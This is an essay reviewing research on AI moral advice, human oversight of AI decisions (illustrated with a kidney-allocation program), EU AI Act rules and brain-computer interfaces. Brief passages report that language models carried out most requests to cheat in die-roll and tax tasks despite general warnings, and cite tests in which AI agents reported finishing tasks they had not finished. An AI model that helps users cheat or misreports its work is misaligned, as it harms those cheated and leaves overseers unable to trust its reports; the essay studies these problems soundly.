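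Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who correctly remembered both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may be those it affects most. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the results show the gap between people given opposite recommendations but not how far each recommendation moved them. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

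*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice that favoured either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed that a philosopher had written it. Selfish advice moved answers about 13 points towards the selfish end of a 100-point scale. The supposed author again made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

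The second study tested whether people would be less influenced by a program that had already given them bad advice. The 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma, then tried out a program called AdviceAI. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one participant who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance would bring harmony to the project. Participants rated the useful version 38 and the useless one −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then read sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, and it influenced them equally. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average.

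That average probably overstates the effect of moral advice in general. People sometimes change their answers without any advice, and the researchers chose two dilemmas on which the advice had already worked in the first study. The direction of the advice still mattered, so random changes cannot explain the whole result.

In a third study, AdviceAI gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. People might therefore reject obvious nonsense but accept a mistake that sounds reasonable, even from a program that has given them bad advice before. A newer model that writes better might make such mistakes harder to spot.

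These results also show that distrust offers little protection, since people say they trust AI less on moral questions but follow its advice about as much as they follow a person's. A hospital that wants to know how much a program influences its doctors could record each doctor's choice before and after the advice. Asking the doctors would be unreliable, because Krügel's participants misjudged how much the advice had influenced them. Writing down a first answer did not stop Landes's participants from changing it, but it let the researchers measure the change.

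### Biases in the advice

Influential advice does more harm if it has a consistent bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to language models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting.

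Cheung and colleagues also found that models other than GPT-4o, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when a doctor asks whether A should get the kidney instead of B and when the doctor asks whether B should get it instead of A. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views do not hold up, because the way the options were presented distorted the results.

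A hospital can detect such effects by asking each question in several forms, and can ignore the advice if the answers conflict. Omission bias is harder to catch this way. If the ordinary rules would give the kidney to B, a biased model may consistently advise leaving it with B, because giving it to A requires someone to intervene. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may have different biases, so a hospital would need to test the model it uses.

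### How people instruct machines

The way a program asks for instructions can also change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

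| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People who write a rule have to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the die shows a two, whereas people who use the dial can set it towards profit without specifying a lie. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants who used the dial counted as honest only if they set it all the way to accuracy. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported. A second study, of 801 people, found almost the same pattern when participants could choose whether to use the program.

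The experiment concerned cheating for small sums, but a similar effect could occur when a doctor enters values into a moral adviser program. A doctor who sets a dial to "maximise years of life" may exclude many of the same patients as one who writes "pass over patients aged 70 or more", but without having to state that rule or face what it does. The program could reduce this risk by showing how a goal would affect real patients before the doctor confirms it.

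Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for people and those for machines. People carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating across the die-roll task and a similar task about declaring income for tax, while four language models carried out roughly 60–95%. These models might well have helped a doctor justify giving a kidney to a friend, which a colleague might refuse to do.

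The researchers also added warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4 in the die-roll task, but the three newer models still usually cheated. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. This is a problem for broad moral filters like those Giubilini and Savulescu propose, because someone has to foresee a specific misuse before they can ban it.

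### Losing the skill

Even good advice could leave people worse at making decisions on their own. Erler and Müller compare such tools to a calculator, which gives the right answer without making its user better at arithmetic. O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora, who wonders whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked. If she eats it only because a program told her to, she may not recognise that accepting the meal shows respect, and she will be no better prepared next time. On some philosophical views, her action also has less moral worth, because acting morally requires grasping the reasons for the action.

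Philosophers use the term *moral deskilling* for what happens when people hand over their moral reasoning, get too little practice and lose skill they already had. The experiments on moral advice cannot test this because they measured immediate judgements, not ability after months of use.

Medicine offers some evidence from a different skill. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths with a camera. After their hospitals introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths less often than they had before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the decline.

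This makes moral skill loss more plausible but does not demonstrate it. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that doctors practise many times a week, and the AI does part of the looking for them. The closest moral equivalent is noticing that a fact matters, such as patient B caring for a disabled brother. If a program always lists the relevant facts, doctors may stop looking for others. Weighing those facts is less like a visual search, and doctors also practise it without the program, when they talk with patients, colleagues and their own families.

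The risk of skill loss probably also depends on the program's design. An artificial moral adviser weighs moral considerations for the doctor, while a Socratic assistant makes the doctor practise weighing them, so the Socratic assistant should carry less risk. Preparatory training might even improve the skill. But a doctor could come to depend on the assistant's questions and stop asking their own.

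A hospital could look for skill loss by regularly giving doctors practice cases with the program switched off. Researchers can compare detection rates in colonoscopy over time, but no such figure exists for choosing the right patient. The hospital could instead count how many relevant facts each doctor notices and check whether they can explain their choice. It would need to test its doctors before introducing the program so that it could tell whether either ability had declined.

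## Whether a person who approves decisions controls them

A doctor can keep all their skill and still have little control over who gets a kidney. Suppose a program recommends patient A and nothing happens until the doctor presses "Approve". If the doctor has four minutes to decide, cannot see the program's reasons and knows that a refusal may waste the organ, they will nearly always approve.

### What control requires

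In work that started with autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for *meaningful human control*. *Tracking* means the system would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons. *Tracing* means at least one person who designed or runs the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

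A hospital can test for tracking by changing its policy. If it decides adult dependants should count as much as children but the program's recommendations stay the same, the program does not track the hospital's reasons, even if doctors approve its output. Tracing fails if the programmers know the program does badly on rare diseases but assume the doctors will notice, while the doctors assume the programmers have dealt with the problem.

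Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A program that follows a published policy and is run by people who understand it could meet both without any approvals, and a program could fail both even if a doctor signs every decision. Control also does not make a decision good, since a hospital with a prejudiced policy controls a program that carries out that policy faithfully.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish *proximal* reasons, which concern a single action, from *distal* reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake correctly for every pedestrian and still fail to follow its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A person who approves cases one by one mostly checks proximal reasons. A doctor might find each of 50 recommendations defensible and never notice that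 together they pass over older patients.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, instead ask what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a transplant doctor could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really change the outcome | The "Object" button files a comment but leaves the booking in place |
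| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do | The screen does not show that one survival figure is a guess |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The doctor has been awake for 22 hours |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The doctor's bonus depends on the number of transplants |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. A hospital that withholds information from a doctor therefore cannot fairly hold that doctor responsible for the result. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each a given job requires.

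### Measuring the person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to put a number on the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the final decision remains unpredictable to someone who knows the machine's output. For a person who chooses after seeing a recommendation, the formula is:

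responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two options are equally likely. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once the recommendation is known.

Suppose a program recommends accepting half of all kidney offers and waiting on the other half, and a doctor overrules both kinds of recommendation 10% of the time. The doctor also accepts half the offers overall, so H(X) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47, so the doctor's share is 47%. Other rates of overruling give the following shares:

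| How often the doctor overrules the program | Doctor's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 1 time in 10 | 47% |
| Half the time | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

The formula measures how independent a doctor's choices are of the program's recommendations, so a doctor who ignores the program and flips a coin gets 100%, and one who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets 0%. Overruling bad advice counts the same as overruling good advice. A doctor who approves everything unread also gets 0%, as does one who checks every recommendation and finds it correct, although the second has more control because they would have stopped a bad recommendation. To tell these two apart, a hospital could plant faulty recommendations in practice cases and see who objects.

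Douer and Meyer also calculated how large the share should be for a rational person who knows how good the machine is and has the same goals. It depends on the *sensitivity* of the person and of the machine, meaning how well each can tell two kinds of case apart. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. Because the model ignores time pressure, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share in it.

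The result changes if the person and the machine's designers value outcomes differently. In one calculation, the machine was three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share was under 10% when both used the same threshold for acting, but 40–50% when the person's threshold was more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. A doctor who disagrees with the values built into a program therefore has a reason not to follow its advice, even if its forecasts are much better than theirs.

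*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in a laboratory with 60 students acting as factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. An inspector with no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time in the hard version of the task and about 87% in the easy version. Each student worked with two systems, one of each accuracy, for 100 trials per system.

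| Accuracy of student alone | Accuracy of system alone | Best share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The students' share in the decisions was mostly close to optimal, except when they were poor judges using an accurate system. In that case they contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. So when a task has a correct answer and the machine is better than the person at finding it, a larger human share does not indicate a better decision.

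These shares are averages over many decisions, so they are little help to an inquiry into one bad outcome. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes judging a single choice by how reasonable it was given what the person knew then. The best available option scores 1, and a worse one scores e raised to the power of its expected utility minus that of the best option. With the invented weights used earlier, the expected utilities were 2.95 for patient A and 2.10 for patient B, so choosing B would score e^(−0.85), or 0.43. The paper's motivating case is the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned in 2011 after the bank had missed an internal warning about a trader who lost over $2 billion. Ignoring a warning may be reasonable if the system raises many false alarms. For a moral choice, the score depends on whose utilities the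 inquiry uses.

### The drone experiment

A designer can also influence how much a person contributes by limiting the options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They showed 274 people recruited online ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying autonomously. Towards the end of each video, an alert sounded for a critical situation, such as bad weather, a broken propeller or an obstacle, and the display highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They then explained their decision in writing and learned whether the drone had crashed.

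One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI left it available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for that crash.

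People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, whose ratings of their own responsibility did not differ significantly. People with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about why it happened. They rated the developer's responsibility about as highly as the other groups did, so they had not simply shifted the blame to the developer.

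The one-action group was also more accurate, saving more drones, and decided faster than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another overall. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion report on the same experiment, adds that people with six actions started about 15 percentage points behind those with two in accuracy but later caught up. The one-action group enjoyed the task about as much as everyone else, but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and these last two differences grew as the flights went on.

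The only restriction that clearly made the flights safer was also the only one that made people feel less responsible. If the person is there to prevent crashes, the designer should leave only one button, but then the person adds almost nothing. Having someone who is responsible means leaving them a real choice and accepting more crashes. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when safe design leaves the overseer no meaningful choice.

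The gain in safety would be less certain in practice than it appears in the experiment. The one-action group could hardly make a mistake, because the single action was always correct in the flights that counted towards accuracy. If the AI had greyed out the correct action in 5% of flights, that group could not have saved those drones. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

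The responsibility ratings also need careful interpretation. People with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than people with only one, although nobody could have prevented it. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of having control. A company could make people feel more responsible by adding a second button that doesn't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues call such options *pseudo-choices* and, following Sterz and colleagues, argue that they should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

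The dilemma is less severe for moral decisions. Each drone flight had one correct action, so every other option was a possible mistake. In the kidney case, the program can remove patients with the wrong blood type and leave the doctor to choose between two suitable ones. Faas and colleagues' results suggest that the doctor would still feel responsible. But it is difficult to decide who counts as unsuitable. If the program greys out everyone over 70 because they would gain fewer years of life, it has made a moral choice before the doctor sees the screen.

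Sterz and colleagues describe a more flexible way to narrow the options, called *conformal prediction*. A program produces a set of answers with a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made joint decisions more accurate for some tasks, so leaving several options does not always cancel the benefit of machine help. However, guaranteeing that probability requires cases with known answers, so the guarantee would not cover choices between patients.

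### How people and AI perform together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, although many hospitals and governments expect the combination to outperform both. It tended to do so when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to worsen the results.

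*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update by the same group, reaches a similar result with much more data and newer AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. Results varied widely, and chance explains little of the variation, so some combinations do much better than the average. But a hospital cannot assume that adding a doctor to an accurate program will make the forecasts more accurate.

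Combinations of people and programs can lose accuracy because people trust a good system too little, as the weak inspectors in Tel Aviv did, or too much, which is called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is most likely with reliable systems, because a person who rarely finds an error has good reason to attend to other things. After a long period without trouble, this can turn into what psychologists call *learned carelessness*. Improving the program may therefore make people less likely to catch the errors that remain.

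People do catch some errors. Sterz and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline where staff used a computer-generated risk score to decide which calls to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike many overseers, they had other information about each call. Training can also help, particularly if it shows people the system's mistakes before they have to spot them in real work. But training people and showing them the system's confidence level have had inconsistent benefits.

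Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. A judge who first sees that a computer rates a defendant as high-risk tends to notice the evidence that fits the rating. Designers can hide the recommendation until the person has entered their own decision, or make them wait before giving a final answer. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think about a case partly counters the effect, though users like such systems less. The protection is incomplete. In a study by Landes and colleagues, participants wrote down a first answer to a moral dilemma and still moved a long way towards the advice.

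For the kidney program, this suggests showing the doctor the medical facts first, asking for a provisional choice with a reason, and only then showing the recommendation. The doctor usually has several hours before an operation and can spare the extra few minutes.

### Better diagnosis and moral judgement

The case for following the machine is strongest where it is much more accurate than people on questions of fact. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

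These figures limit how useful a physician's veto could be. The system was wrong on 17% of the hard cases, so a physician could have been right where it was wrong in at most 17% of them. If the physician reached that maximum, the system must have been right where the physician was wrong in at least 64%. Even on this assumption, the most favourable to the physician, the system was correct in 79% of the cases where exactly one of them was. A physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would introduce many more errors than they corrected.

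The system's better results in diagnosis are not evidence that it has better moral judgement, because each case in the study had a known diagnosis, while a choice between patients A and B has no established correct answer. The two kinds of question are also easy to confuse on a screen, since a doctor who approves "Patient A" accepts both a forecast and a way of weighing the patients' claims. The doctor may accept the weighing because they trust the forecast.

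The kidney program could separate facts from values by asking the doctor to confirm or challenge the forecasts, then to choose between the patients with those forecasts in view. The doctor would usually have good reason to accept the program's survival figures, but no similar reason to accept its weights. A good choice still depends on both facts and values, because a doctor with good values and a wrong diagnosis can choose the wrong patient. Relying on a better forecast can therefore increase a person's control, provided they understand what it leaves out.

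### Who takes the blame

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. As Sterz and colleagues report, he found that such policies assume people can supervise algorithms, while the evidence suggests that they often cannot. In his view, the rules can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who signs each decision. He would require institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often buy AI because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to catch the AI's mistakes.

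Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer apply the term to people whom designers keep in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even though they may be unable to do so. A doctor could be in this position after signing off on a transplant at 3 a.m. because the screen showed the wrong blood type as verified, if the doctor had no practical way to discover the mistake.

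Researchers who design oversight mostly accept these criticisms but reply that they apply only to bad oversight. Sterz and colleagues want lawmakers to keep human oversight as a safeguard but to specify the conditions it needs to work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, treats the overseer's motivation as part of the problem. People who identify with the role see their contribution as meaningful, and a satisfying job may encourage them to take it seriously. The paper concedes that designers cannot stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Good job design also cannot give a doctor information that the program lacks.

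Baum and colleagues address a newer problem, that AI agents act too often for anyone to approve each step. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she reviews every reply, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she only checks the totals occasionally, she will miss much of what she cares about. They propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which she writes a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values to apply in unclear cases, and when to hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

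In their example, the agent declines meetings for reasons that each look sound, but it turns away a disproportionate number of students who want supervision. The research leader never wrote down that mentoring mattered to her. She discovers the omission by looking at a week of decisions together, and might have missed it if she had approved them one at a time. A transplant service could use the same method to check whether its program regularly passes over patients with adult dependants.

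But the harm may already have happened by the time someone inspects the pattern. A student can book another meeting, but a patient who has missed a kidney may die before the next offer. Anticipatory oversight therefore works better for many small, reversible decisions than as a replacement for a doctor's judgement about each organ. Baum and colleagues present it as an addition to case-by-case intervention, and argue that people should delay using a high-risk agent that they cannot properly inspect and correct. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so inspectors cannot rely on an agent's own account.

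Baum and colleagues also separate explanation from blame. Under what they call *strict moral answerability*, the research leader must explain and justify her agenda when the agent causes harm, even if she was not at fault. This would ensure that someone has to answer for the agent's actions, but it could also create a new moral crumple zone if employers or courts treat being answerable as being guilty. Asking the companies that built and deployed the agent to answer for their decisions too, which the account allows, would protect against this.

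### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for *high-risk* AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

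- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these provisions cover causal power and knowledge fairly well. Allowing a doctor only to press "Approve" would not satisfy them, because the doctor could not override the system.

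Sterz and colleagues find several weaknesses in the list. It combines a concrete requirement for a stop button with a vague one for understanding, and it includes automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It also omits the system's inputs, although an overseer who understands the output perfectly can still miss that a clerk entered the wrong blood type. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement in any case, because people can know about a bias and still have it. A hospital would learn more by testing how many planted errors its doctors catch.

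These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to a kidney program. Standards bodies have until then to specify what effective oversight involves, and courts will have to settle anything the standards leave unclear.

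### Military decisions

Governments have made similar promises about weapons. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, November 2026), but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

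A person who approves a decision may have very little control over it. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have classed it as a military target. The pilot can choose not to fire, but knows only what the drones report. A faster link between pilot and machine, including the brain interfaces that armed forces have studied, would not by itself provide an independent source of information. To have more control, the pilot would need another way to check the target and enough time to use it, but both reduce the speed that makes such systems attractive in war.

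## Reading a person's judgement from the brain

In the implant version of the kidney example, a program works out from the doctor's brain activity whether they agree with the recommendation, so the doctor never presses "Approve". Researchers can already decode movement and speech well enough for a man with severe paralysis to keep a full-time job. They have had much less success decoding agreement, and even a perfectly decoded reaction might not be the doctor's judgement.

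### From neurons to words

A speech implant records from the part of the brain that controls the mouth, tongue and throat. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the first steps. Surgeons place arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the motor cortex, and equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. In each 10- or 20-millisecond interval, software counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that nearby neurons have fired, and measures the strength of the signal. These numbers are called *features*. Firing rates drift during a session, so the software also subtracts each electrode's average.

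A decoder then turns the features into an output. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the user is trying to make. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles the user's old one can read them aloud. Cursor control works in much the same way, but the decoder produces movements and clicks.

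Part of the output therefore comes from the language model rather than the brain. If the recorded sounds fit two words equally well, the model picks the one that makes more sense in the sentence. This corrects many mistakes but can also turn noise into a fluent sentence that the user did not intend. The user rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct".

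### Speed and accuracy

That user is a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researchers present, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He had to try to speak, which researchers call *attempted speech*. He could correct each sentence before rating it. The decoder got 53.3% of sentences completely right, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

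Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, published an early result from its speech trial on October 28, 2026. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8% of words. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, mainly to count complications from the device and the surgery over 12 months. 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) notes that Neuralink has not specified whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. The same article gives Stanford University's 2023 result for comparison. All the results below used a vocabulary of about 125,000 words.

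| Attempted speech | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Home user copying sentences, with voice | 31 | under 1% |
| Home user copying sentences, silently | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

If errors are independent, a 5.8% error rate means that a ten-word sentence comes out entirely right only about 55% of the time. Speech implants are also still much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words per minute according to the 2025 review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. But they are no longer limited to set texts. Paradromics, another implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

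Researchers measure cursor control in bits of information per second. Card and colleagues' participant reached 2.90 bits per second with electrodes in the speech area. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and that one of them passed 10 bits per second in his first week. People using an ordinary mouse manage 8 to 10. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for speech and for control of computers and a robotic arm.

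In all these trials, the person tries to do something and the decoder identifies the attempted action. A doctor with such an implant could choose "Patient A" by trying to move a cursor to the name or trying to say it. This would be as deliberate as using a mouse, and the doctor would be in the loop in the ordinary sense. The implant in the kidney example instead reads a reaction that the doctor has not tried to express.

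### Inner speech and a mental password

Inner speech, the voice many people hear in their heads when they think, comes closer to that. Kunz and colleagues studied it in four people with ALS or a stroke. Imagining a word produced much the same pattern in the motor cortex as trying to say it, only weaker. A decoder worked in real time as three participants imagined saying sentences that the researchers gave them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14–33% of words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was 26–54%.

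The researchers then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Recordings from her speech area contained some information about each arrow, probably because she was repeating the directions to herself. The effect disappeared when the task involved only one arrow or copying a line drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

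Freer thoughts were much harder to decode. When participants thought about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they cleared their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, though they say better recording technology might make this possible.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could still pick up some inner speech, so the researchers tested two protections. First, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate. It can work because brain activity differs between attempted and inner speech in a way that reflects the intention to move. Second, for people who want to communicate by inner speech, they tested a mental password, a keyword the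 user must think of before the system decodes anything else. In one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time.

That is about one mistake in 80 attempts, which would be good enough for conversation but not for booking transplants. A password also controls only when the decoder runs. Suppose the doctor unlocks it and thinks, "B has waited six years, so perhaps B, but A has two children." People talk to themselves like this while they are still deciding, and they often rehearse arguments they go on to reject. Even an error-free transcript would contain several possible answers, and the program would have to guess which one the doctor had settled on.

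### Approval, disapproval and moral conflict

A decoder might detect approval directly, without decoding words. Gherman and Zander (2024), in *Decoding Moral Judgement from Text*, tried this in a pilot study with three people wearing caps with 64 scalp electrodes. The participants watched 16 one-minute videos about racism, sexism, immigration and homosexuality. After each video, they read ten statements, presented as internet comments, one word at a time. The last word determined the statement's moral meaning, as in "Uganda's gay people deserve prison". Participants then pressed a key to agree, disagree or report uncertainty.

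The researchers trained a program to tell approval from disapproval using the one second of brain activity after a statement's last word appeared. They left out statements on which a participant was uncertain or gave an unexpected answer. Using activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the word appeared, the program was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Using a longer period, from 400 to 1,000 milliseconds, raised this to 57%. Only one participant's result, 65%, was statistically significant.

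The program was much better at separating morally charged words from neutral ones such as "idea" and "fact", with 77–78% accuracy. That may overstate how well it detected moral reactions, because the charged words always ended a sentence and came just before the participant had to respond, while the neutral words came earlier. The program may partly have detected that a sentence was over.

The distinction that is easier to decode is less useful for the kidney program, because it would show that the doctor had noticed a moral question, which is obvious from the task, but not whether they favoured patient A. Gherman and Zander suggest better analysis methods and plan a larger study of people with clear moral views on the topics. This should make approval easier to decode, but it would leave out the people and cases for which guidance to a machine is most needed. The researchers also used participants'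 key presses to check the labels, so they already had the answers that the decoder was meant to match.

Brain imaging has produced clearer results about moral *conflict*. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, asked people to rate how severe a moral violation each of a set of pictures showed. The participants then lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and chose the worse violation from pairs of these pictures. In other trials, they chose the larger picture. The researchers defined the moral conflict in a pair as:

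conflict = 100% − |rating of picture 1 − rating of picture 2|

Activity rose with moral conflict in three regions: the back of the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. No region responded significantly to both moral conflict and conflict about size, although the same mathematical model described people's speed and accuracy in both tasks.

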